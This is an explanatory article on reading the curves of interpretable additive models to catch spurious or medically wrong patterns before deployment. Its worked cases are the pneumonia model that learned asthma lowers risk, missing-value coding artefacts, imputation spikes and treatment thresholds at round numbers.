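# Inspecting a model's learned curves and weights to find spurious or scientifically wrong behaviour before deployment

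## How a model can be drawn, and what a reader looks for

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past records, that turns a set of inputs into an estimate. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood tests to estimate their chance of dying. Many of the most accurate kinds of model, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in so many ways at once that no manageable set of pictures covers what they have learned. An additive model is simpler. It has one curve for each input, takes one number from each curve, and bases its prediction only on the sum, so the curves fully specify the model. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024), a paper on predicting survival times, uses this property to define a "glass-box" model as one "completely described by a collection of simple plots".

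Doctors, engineers or chemists can therefore look through the whole model before anyone relies on it. They mostly look for two kinds of problem. A spurious pattern is a relation that helps prediction on the data at hand but would fail or mislead in the intended use. A scientifically wrong pattern has a direction or form that contradicts well-established knowledge of the subject. A pattern can be both. Spurious patterns that look sensible are hard to catch, because nothing in the plot alerts the reader to a problem.

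### The formula and one prediction

Statisticians write the additive model as

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value for the given inputs. If the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 or 0, $E[y]$ is the probability of a yes. The constant $b$ is the same for everybody. The value of input $j$ is $x_j$, and its shape function $f_j$ is the learned curve that gives the input's contribution at each value. An interaction term $f_{ij}$ is a surface, drawn as a heat map, that gives the joint contribution of two inputs beyond their separate curves. Models usually keep only a few such pairs. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in a 46-input model of pneumonia deaths.

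The link function $g$ connects the sum to the prediction. For a probability $p$, the usual choice is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which lets the sum take any value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. If every curve were a straight line and there were no heat maps, the formula would be ordinary logistic regression.

In a made-up model of pneumonia deaths with a constant of -2.2, a patient's age contributes +0.7 and her temperature -0.2, so her log-odds score is -2.2 + 0.7 - 0.2 = -1.7. That score corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.7), or about 15%. The constant alone would give about 10%, which is close to the overall rate in both of the hospital datasets that Caruana and colleagues studied.

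The vertical axis of these plots is in log-odds. A contribution of +0.7 doubles the odds wherever the patient starts, but its effect in percentage points varies. It raises the probability from 10% to 18% for a patient who starts at a score of -2.2, and from 50% to 67% for one who starts at zero.

### Why each curve has to average zero

The formula does not determine the height of each curve. Adding 1 to every point of one curve and subtracting 1 from every point of another changes both plots but no predictions. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026), a study of earthquake damage, gives a similar example. A model with a constant of 5 makes the same predictions as one with a constant of 8 whose curve is 1 lower and whose heat map is 2 lower. Someone comparing the two sets of plots would think the models disagreed.

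Software removes this ambiguity by centring. It shifts each term to average zero over the training data and adds the term's original average to the constant. A positive contribution then means more risk than that input contributes on average, and a negative one means less. Caruana and colleagues point out that centring also makes it safe to delete a term, because the average score does not change.

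The position of zero on a centred plot can mislead a reader. If 10% of patients have a condition and the model scores them 1.0 higher than everyone else, the centred plot puts them at +0.9 and the rest at -0.1. The model learned the gap of 1.0, but where zero falls within that gap depends only on how common the condition was in the training data.

Even after centring, part of the age curve could still move into a heat map for age and cancer without changing the predictions. Van Ness and colleagues prevent this by fitting the single-input curves first, freezing them, and then fitting the heat maps only to what the curves leave unexplained. Even then, when inputs rise and fall together, equally accurate models fitted to the same data can have different curves.

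### How software finds the curves

The traditional method uses splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from short polynomials. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses many small decision trees instead. Training starts from the constant alone. The software fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only one input, then adds a hundredth of the tree's output to the score. In the settings that Hsiao and colleagues used, each tree has at most three leaves. The software cycles through all the inputs this way for up to 5,000 rounds. Because each tree depends on a single input, all the trees for that input add up to one staircase-shaped curve. Afterwards the software tests pairs of inputs on the errors that remain and keeps the most useful pairs. Neural additive models replace the trees with a small neural network.

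The fitting method affects which details appear in a model's curves. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that splines predicted less accurately than trees and missed detail that the tree-based curves showed. They thought this detail was probably real. Van Ness and colleagues found that neural networks tend to smooth over jumps. To fix this, they cut each input into bins, but this made the curves too jagged, so they blended neighbouring bins. When a plot shows no sharp step, the data may not contain one, or the fitting method may have smoothed it out.

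Some additive models have another part to plot besides the shape functions. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) extends the design to graphs, which are networks of points and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Its model also learns a weighting that scales contributions according to how far away in the graph the information lies. The reader has to combine the plot of this weighting with the others, because a large contribution with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the prediction, and a negative weight would reverse a contribution's sign.

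### Partial dependence plots

All the plots so far are working parts of the model. A partial dependence plot looks much the same on the page but is a summary, and it can summarise any model, including one that nobody could draw whole. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the method. To draw the plot for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 20, leaves all the other inputs alone, runs the model on every patient and averages the predictions. The same procedure with 21, 22 and so on gives the rest of the curve. In symbols, the height of the curve at value $v$ of input $j$ is

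$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat f(v, x_{-j,i})$$

where $\hat f$ is the model, $N$ the number of patients and $x_{-j,i}$ the remaining inputs of patient $i$.

For an additive model with no interaction terms, averaging the scores in this way returns the shape function plus a constant. For other models, the average can hide effects that cancel out. If a drug raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its partial dependence plot is flat.

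The procedure can also create unrealistic patients. For example, setting everyone's age to 20 produces twenty-year-olds with the kidneys and medical histories of eighty-year-olds. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that such plots can mislead when inputs depend on each other, because the model has seen little or no data with these combinations. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), the model's predictions for such combinations mostly reflect how the particular learning method extrapolates.

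A shape function is exactly what the model computes, so it has neither defect as a description of the model, but it can still be quite wrong about patients.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are records they set aside at random before training. This check catches a model that has merely memorised its training records, but it misses a spurious pattern because a random split puts the pattern in both the training data and the held-out data.

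*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Tests on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed which of the two it had learned.

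Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Of the images from one system, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the other. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

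The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that last figure is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). A further experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When the cases were divided evenly, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When pneumonia rates differed tenfold between the systems, the shortcut raised the network's score on held-out images, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

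Testing on data that break a spurious pattern can show whether a model relies on it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for models that carry out instructions given in language. It crosses the visual cues with the tasks, so a model that follows the cue attempts the wrong task. Somebody has to suspect a cue before designing such a test, and data from other hospitals may contain the same pattern if those hospitals treat similar patients the same way. A reader of an additive model doesn't need to suspect anything in advance, because a hospital code with a large effect would appear among the plots. This works only if the inputs mean something to a person, which the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray does not.

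### What an odd curve may turn out to be

A reader who finds something strange then needs to work out where it came from. It may be a recording artefact, caused by how people entered the data. If hospital staff type 0 for a heart rate that nobody measured, the curve will have an odd shape at 0 that has nothing to do with stopped hearts. Or the input may be a shortcut, which predicts the label because of how the data were produced rather than through the thing to be predicted, as the hospital did in the X-ray study.

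A true pattern that is wrong for the intended use is harder to deal with, because the data contain no error. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This was accurate because hospitals had treated those patients intensively, but it was dangerous in a model meant to decide whom to admit.

An input can also be a proxy for a variable that the model was not given. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that elevation is a proxy in their earthquake model, perhaps for soil conditions. A proxy is often useful, and it does no harm as long as its link to the missing variable holds wherever people use the model. Where data are sparse, a dip or spike in a curve may just be noise from a few records.

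Unwanted dependence on a protected trait, such as race or sex, differs from all of these because the pattern can be stable and accurate but still objectionable. More data will not settle whether a model should use the pattern. Deleting the trait from the inputs may not remove the dependence if other inputs act as proxies for it.

These explanations overlap, and a reader can seldom tell from the shape of a curve which one applies. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the finer details of their plots could come from overfitting, correlation or interaction with other variables (measured or not), or real events in patients' lives such as retirement. The right repair depends on the cause. A coding error needs cleaner data and a noisy stretch needs more records, while a true but dangerous pattern may need someone to change the curve by hand.

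### What belongs beside each curve

A reader can't tell from a curve alone how many records support each part of it, so the plot should include a histogram of the data underneath. In the pneumonia model, the risk seems to fall after age 100. Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real because the data include very few patients over 95 and the error bars there are wide.

Those bars are the second thing to look for. An uncertainty band is meant to show how different the result would be if one collected a new dataset and trained the model again, as Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. In practice, researchers imitate new datasets by resampling the old one, but they plot different quantities. Caruana and colleagues refitted their model 100 times and drew one standard deviation either way. Van Ness and colleagues draw a confidence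 interval for the mean of the refitted curves, which is narrower and shrinks as the number of refits grows. Fang and colleagues regard resampling for EBMs as slow and only loosely justified. They instead derive intervals from theory, by averaging the trees rather than adding them as an ordinary EBM does. Their proofs assume that the true relation is additive and that no region of the inputs is nearly empty of data, although such regions are where a reader would most like to have a band.

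A band of this kind cannot rule out a spurious pattern. If every hospital record contains the same distortion, every refit will reproduce it, and the band around it will be narrow.

All the curves should also share one vertical scale. The contribution of age runs from about -0.27 to +0.35 in the pneumonia model, but only from about -0.04 to +0.03 in a second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts return to hospital within 30 days. If each curve were stretched to fill its own frame, the two would look equally important. Heat maps should likewise share one colour scale. In the published figure of the pneumonia model, the line graphs share a scale but each heat map has its own, so the same shade represents different values in neighbouring maps.

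People may also not look at all of a model, even when all of it can be drawn. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a reader to get through with patience, but the 30-day model has 4,456. With that many, people sort the terms by importance, commonly measured as the average size of a term's contribution across the training data, and start at the top. Anything rare tends to rank low on this measure, because a condition that affects one patient in a thousand adds little to the average even if it moves that patient's score by two points. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution a term can make for any single patient.

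## A pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The asthma pattern had been known for about twenty years when Caruana and colleagues plotted it. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely be treated at home with antibiotics. They used logistic regression, neural networks, rule learning and several other methods to predict which patients would die, and hoped to test one of the models in a clinical trial.

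### The rule

The records came from 78 American hospitals and covered 14,199 adults, all inpatients, who had pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight of the project's models on these records in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They acknowledged that using such a model to decide who could stay at home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

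*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner searched 9,847 training records for rules of the form "if a patient has these findings, predict this outcome". One rule put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 in the low-risk group. A second program then chose which rules to keep. It penalized classifying a patient who died as low-risk more heavily than classifying a survivor as high-risk. When the rules for a patient disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction. The finished sets were long (90 to 427 rules in the 1997 comparison), but a person could read any rule on its own.

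*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a program that learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. The researchers showed the rule to doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

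If the doctors were right, patients with asthma had a low risk in hospital because of the care they received there, and they would lose that protection at home. The project's underlying assumption, that low-risk patients could safely be treated at home, would therefore be wrong for them.

This story is thinly documented. Neither of the two papers from the 1990s prints the asthma rule, which is known from Caruana's later accounts. Of these, the 2015 paper states that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in the 2017 account the doctors say only that this probably happened. None of the accounts gives the number of asthmatics who went to intensive care or compares their death rate with that of other asthmatics.

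Another explanation also fits the data. If doctors admitted asthmatics as a precaution, even with mild pneumonia, the asthmatics in the hospital records would have been less ill to begin with than other patients. Inputs such as blood pressure and blood oxygen would correct for some of this difference, but probably not all. Under either explanation, asthma isn't protective, and a doctor deciding whom to send home should not rely on the pattern.

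### Why the researchers held back the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match the results of a 2005 paper by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* studied a different group of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some treated at home. Its models predicted a broader outcome that covered death, severe complications and emergencies such as respiratory failure that led to intensive care.

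The network was less exceptional than the gap of 0.09 suggests. On the same test patients, the rule learner scored 0.851 and an ordinary neural network 0.854. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601. Cooper and colleagues thought how they had selected its inputs might explain the drop. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. The 1997 comparison instead measured the death rate among patients predicted to survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

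In the 2005 study, the network would have admitted 43% of the test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59%. The researchers estimated that a reduction of this size would save American emergency departments about $1.5 billion a year, in 1994 dollars. But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, and the estimate assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home.

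The asthma problem alone was not a reason to reject the network, since Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs, such as retraining it without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs. The researchers were worried because they had found the problem in a different model, the rule learner. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network almost certainly had too, and it might have picked up others that no rule had exposed. For example, pregnant women might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The 1997 paper also notes that it is difficult to inspect a trained network or to add medical knowledge to it.

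None of these accounts reports a direct check of the network. The researchers could easily have checked the effect of asthma by running the network on the same patients with and without the condition and comparing the predictions. Repeating this for all 46 inputs would have amounted to drawing partial dependence plots. The network was easier to inspect than the story implies, although standard methods for examining neural networks came later.

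The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data on 14,199 inpatients to derive a simple rule that sorts patients into five classes. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a model that predicted deaths reduced hospital resource use without harming patients.

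### The same patients in 2015

Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and kept the original split between training and test data. Their 56-term additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Some of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the form of the inputs. Logistic regression received age and the laboratory results in ranges that doctors had chosen, such as 64 to 68 years for age. With the same ranges, the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of the difference. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores, so it is safer to conclude that the additive model was about as accurate as the others than that it was better.

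Many of the plots agreed with medical knowledge. Risk rises steeply as the breathing rate climbs from 28 to 60 breaths a minute, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point to the log-odds score. Several others needed explaining.

The asthma plot has only two values, and the one for patients with asthma is lower. The researchers repeated the explanation from the 1990s without testing it.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. They wrote that further investigation should decide whether to change the two terms, but they did not report doing any. Caruana later named heart disease as another example. He believes that the old network had learned these patterns too, and that nobody noticed because the rule learner, which had exposed the asthma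 problem, produced no rules about them.

One weakness in the explanation for chest pain is that the input may record a symptom of the current illness. The 2015 paper calls it "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient who has been seeing doctors for some time. The 1997 paper, which lists the inputs for the same records, calls it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If hospitals recorded that, the pain may still have sent people to hospital sooner, but they need not have been under medical care already. A doctor could not tell this from the plot and its label alone.

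The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs quickly, passing zero at about 70. It jumps slightly at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a cause, because people who stopped working at around 65 may have become less active, changed their health insurance or put off seeing a doctor. The error bars are fairly narrow there, so the jump may be real, but none of the inputs records retirement and the paper does not explain the two-year delay.

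A second jump comes at age 86. It may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact, since the error bars are wider there. The researchers proposed training on another sample to see whether the jump reappeared, but did not report doing so.

The age curve falls above 100. The paper mentions overfitting as a possible explanation, but also that people who live this long may be unusually robust. Caruana's 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, show a smoothed version of the curve that no longer falls. He warns that smoothing only makes the problem look solved and can push the curve's detail into the heat maps. His later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, uses a more direct repair and forces the curve never to fall with age. This removes the implausible shape but adds no information about people over 100.

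The heat map for age and cancer shows that, among patients with cancer, risk is highest for the youngest adults. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to childhood cancers that were still uncured at age 18. The data record whether a patient has cancer but not its type or when it began, so nobody could check this explanation with the same data.

### Correct for an insurer, dangerous for admissions

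An insurer that sets prices or puts money aside needs to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals normally give. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern makes the model more accurate for this purpose. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know something else. If $x$ stands for everything the model knows about a patient, the records allow it to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual hospital care})$$

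but the admission decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{treatment at home})$$

and on the difference between the two. A patient with terminal cancer may have a high risk in both places and gain little from admission. A patient with mild pneumonia and no other illness may have a low risk in both. Asthmatics are a problem because, on the doctors' account, their risk is low in hospital and high at home, and the hospital records show only the first of these.

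Acting on the model would also change the care that its accuracy depends on. If hospitals sent asthmatics home because the model predicted low risk, more of them would die, and the asthma curve would become wrong for the insurer too.

Accuracy on held-out records can't show which uses a model is suited to, because the held-out patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. Fixing the model to make it safer for admission decisions would probably lower its accuracy on those records slightly.

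### What number should replace the asthma term?

Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The choice can change what happens to a patient. Suppose a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%, and that everything except asthma gives a patient a log-odds score of -4.2, or a risk of 1.5%. If the learned asthma term is -0.5, her predicted risk drops to 0.9% and she goes home. Without the term it is 1.5% and she stays. If an expert redraws the term at +0.5, it becomes 2.4%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

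Deleting the term means assuming that asthma makes no difference to risk once the other inputs are known, which the doctors did not believe. Redrawing the term fits their view that asthma raises the risk, but the paper does not give the size of the increase. That size can't be estimated from the data, because they contain no asthmatics who went without hospital care.

Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would show how outcomes differ between the two, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this in 1997 as unethical because some severely ill people who needed a hospital would be sent home. They planned instead to study records that included patients treated at home and to predict outcomes separately for each setting. This would help, but doctors had chosen which patients to send home, and the asthmatics they chose were probably the least ill.

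Changing the outcome that the model predicts could also help a little. The 2005 study counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad outcome, even if the patient survived. Under that definition, asthmatic patients who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would no longer count as successes, but those admitted only as a precaution still would.

The 1997 paper also suggested a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial could show whether a repaired model is safe to use, but it would not isolate the effect of asthma. Without better evidence, the height of the redrawn asthma term is a medical judgement. A hospital could avoid having to choose it by leaving asthmatics out of the model and letting doctors decide about them.

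Removing asthma from the data before training would be worse than editing its term afterwards. The model could then learn part of the same pattern from other inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing. It would still underestimate the risk for some asthmatics, and no asthma plot would show the error. Caruana therefore advises keeping a suspect input during training and changing its term afterwards. People also need to check any heat maps that include the input, because part of the effect may remain there.

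In later talks, Caruana presents the pneumonia model as an example of the faults people can find and repair. He does not describe a hospital using the repaired model to decide admissions, so the talks give no evidence of how either repair would affect patients.

### A model with 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts returns to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs that included test results, drugs and earlier visits. Its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees, which add together many decision trees and produce no such set of plots. But reviewing the model's 4,456 terms at one minute each would take about 74 hours.

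The researchers looked at three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model, and showed the six terms that raised each patient's predicted risk the most. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, all six were drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. A doctor could tell from this list that the patient was seriously ill with cancer.

The six plots still explain only part of the prediction. The average readmission rate of 8.91% corresponds to a score of about -2.3, and this patient's score is about +2.5, so all the terms together add roughly 4.9. The six plotted terms contribute about 1.5 of that, and terms not shown in the figure contribute the rest.

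A doctor reading such a list can also miss a problem like the one in the asthma plot. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, so it would come near the end of a list that starts with the largest increases. To find it, the doctor would have to pick a patient with asthma and look at both ends of the list.

Ranking terms for the model as a whole can also miss a dangerous pattern that is spread over several related inputs. One measure Caruana and colleagues suggest is the loss of AUC when a term is removed. The model has separate but heavily overlapping terms for a patient's inpatient visits in the last 3, 6 and 12 months. Removing one may reduce AUC only slightly because the others carry much of the same information, so all three could rank low even if they shared a dangerous pattern.

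Some of the terms the researchers did examine resemble the asthma case. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis, and the paper attributes their lower risk to their regular care. The model could mislead a hospital that used it to decide which patients could have fewer appointments.

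A reviewer can miss a detail even in a curve they inspect. On the full age plot, which runs from birth to over 100, the curve looks almost flat before 50. When the researchers enlarged the first two years, they found that newborns had a clearly lower risk, but this reduction disappeared after two or three months. They suggest this is because hospitals do not send newborns home if they seem to be in danger. The dip is larger than the rise in risk at the oldest ages, but it takes up only a tiny fraction of the plot's width.

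## Hospital records: missing values, round numbers and leaked labels

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model came from how hospitals treated patients. Other patterns come from how staff filled in the records or how researchers turned them into training data. A model's curves can show the effects of missing values, fixed treatment thresholds, and labels calculated from the model's own inputs.

### Heart rates that nobody recorded

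In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which stands for a rate that staff did not measure or assumed was normal. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the heart-rate curve looked odd. Risk was high for very slow heart rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), but the curve was flat between 40 and 120, a range that covers almost every healthy adult. They checked the records and found no patients with rates between 40 and 120.

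*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects predictions. In its EBM, patients whose heart rate is coded as 0 get a contribution of -0.04, the lowest on the curve. Any rate in the gap, which the paper puts at 38 to 125, gets +0.22. Suppose a nurse records a healthy heart rate of 80 for one of two identical patients and leaves the other's blank. If the model gives the patient with the blank record a 10% risk of death, it gives the other about 12.6%.

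The software has no records inside the gap, so it draws a level line between the two abnormal groups, and the flat stretch doesn't estimate anyone's risk. Chen and colleagues expect random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to make a similar mistake, since most methods interpolate where they have no data. Testing on held-out records won't reveal the error, because their normal heart rates are also coded as 0. The error matters once a hospital uses the model on patients whose normal heart rates are recorded as actual numbers.

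A histogram is enough to confirm this fault, but earlier users of the data had missed it, according to Chen and colleagues. The team repaired the model without retraining it, by lowering the flat stretch to about the level at 0. This assumes that a zero means a normal heart rate, although some patients with a zero may not have had their heart rate measured. The repair also gives a rate of 40 the same risk as a rate of 120, which can't be checked against the data.

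### Gaps filled with an average

Many learning methods can't handle missing values, so analysts often fill each gap with a guess, which is called imputation. The most common guess is probably the average of the recorded values. Chen and colleagues show an effect of this in a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-II, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One input is the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. A higher ratio is healthier, and the predicted risk of death generally falls as the ratio rises, but it also dips sharply at about 323.

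Clinicians had not measured the ratio for 60% of the patients. They often skip the measurement if they pinch a patient's fingertip and the colour returns quickly. Imputation gave this fairly healthy group the average of the recorded ratios, 323.6, so the model correctly learned that most patients at that value were at low risk. The higher curve on both sides of the dip suggests that patients whose ratio really was about 323 were in more danger, but the model gives them the same low score.

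The dip barely affects the model's accuracy because the model is right about the 60%. An analyst can confirm the cause by comparing the position of the dip with the average of the recorded values. Filling gaps with the average leaves that average unchanged, so the comparison works even if the analyst doesn't know which values were filled in.

Chen and colleagues automated the check. Their program measures how sharply the curve bends at each bin, which is a small range of values that share one height. If the bins have equal width $h$ and bin $k$ has height $f_k$, this measure is proportional to

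$$\frac{f_{k+1} - 2f_k + f_{k-1}}{h^2}$$

The program marks roughly the most extreme 5% of bins as outliers and raises an alarm if one of them contains the input's average. It raised alarms for 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II. If the outliers were unrelated to the averages, we would expect fewer than one alarm. One of the four spikes, on the heart-rate curve, was so small that the researchers had not spotted it by eye.

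To correct the P/F ratio curve, the analyst has to give missing values their own code, such as -1, and retrain the model. Redrawing the curve, which fixed the pneumonia model's heart rates, would not work here. Healthy patients with no measurement and sicker patients with a real ratio of 323 share the same point on the curve, so any height chosen for that point would be wrong for at least one group.

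### What a separate code can reveal

Giving missing values a separate code puts those patients at their own point on the curve. If values were missing by chance, these patients would be a random sample, and their point should be close to zero, which is the average after centring. Chen and colleagues turn this into a significance test by dividing the height of the point by its standard error. For bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, the test rejected the hypothesis that values were missing by chance.

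They argue that their test is more reliable than the standard one, Little's test, when 20% or 30% of the values are missing. In simulations where values were missing by chance, their test gave a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets and Little's in 5.5% to 7%. But both tests used a 5% significance level, so Little's false alarm rate was about what it should be. When values were not missing by chance, Little's test always detected it, whereas the new test missed 9% to 11.5% of cases. The advantage of the new test is that its plot shows how the patients with missing values differ.

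Training a second EBM to predict which values are missing can help explain why they are missing. In MIMIC-II, a missing bilirubin result strongly predicted a missing sodium result, but missing sodium predicted missing bilirubin poorly. This is because the laboratories' comprehensive panel includes both tests, while the basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin. Urea results were more likely to be missing for patients with a normal temperature, perhaps because doctors saw less need for a blood test.

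A single input can also have values missing for several reasons. Chen and colleagues trained a model of infant deaths on American birth records from 2013, which have two codes for a father's unknown education. Risk was slightly above average when the information had been withheld. The other code covered the 10% of records from areas that still used a 1989 birth certificate without the question, and their risk was slightly below average. The form itself doesn't affect a baby's survival, so these areas presumably differed from the rest of the country in other ways. As they switch to the new certificate, the group will shrink and its makeup may change, which would make the learned value less accurate.

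Caruana advises analysts to start by giving missing values unique codes instead of imputing them. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) similarly gives missingness separate terms in the model. The clinicians surveyed in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) also preferred models that work with missing values directly. But the height of the curve at a "missing" code partly reflects which patients doctors choose to test, so the code's meaning will change if a hospital starts testing everyone.

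### Jumps at round numbers

Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". The idea is that a doctor's decision may change abruptly at a round number, but a patient's body doesn't. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a decision could shape a curve.

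Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with some blood measurement, and a treatment holds the risk at a constant level. The treatment does more harm than good at low values and starts to help where the two risks cross. If doctors start treating exactly there, the observed risk levels off without a jump. If they wait for a higher, round-number threshold, patients just below it miss a treatment that would help them, and the observed risk drops suddenly at the threshold. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the observed risk rises to a peak and then falls gradually.

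The risk curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has such a hump. In MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston records with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls, although higher creatinine means worse kidney function. Two widely used scores for intensive-care patients, APACHE II and SOFA, have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues also plotted treatment rates by creatinine level and found that use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

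The sodium curve has a similar shape. Risk rises above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as expected, but starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records show that patients with high levels received more water and electrolyte replacement. As with asthma, using this curve to choose whom to treat could harm the patients who need treatment most.

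Some of these patterns are weaker in more recent data. In MIMIC-II, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, and then levelled off. That rise is much smaller in later versions of the dataset. The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, but the one at 80 remains. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the changes to better care.

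### Treatment, bins or noise?

An EBM draws every curve as a staircase, so a step alone is weak evidence of a treatment threshold. Lengerich and colleagues test each step by replacing it with a straight ramp between the neighbouring points and comparing how well the two versions fit the data:

$$T = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde f)$$

Here $f$ is the original curve, $\tilde f$ is the version with the ramp, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the observed deaths and survivals more probable. A large positive $T$ is evidence that the jump is real. Refitting the model to resampled data shows how much $T$ varies.

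This deals with some of the effects of binning, but testing on the training records favours the step, because training fitted the step heights to those records, including their noise, while the ramp was not fitted. Testing every step of every curve will also find some jumps by chance. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can produce apparent jumps, and they rely on resampling to show where the curve is uncertain.

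A real jump may still have nothing to do with treatment. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model changes abruptly at the edges of the gap, where the recorded values begin. Staff who round their readings could also create a bump by recording the same number for a mixed group of patients.

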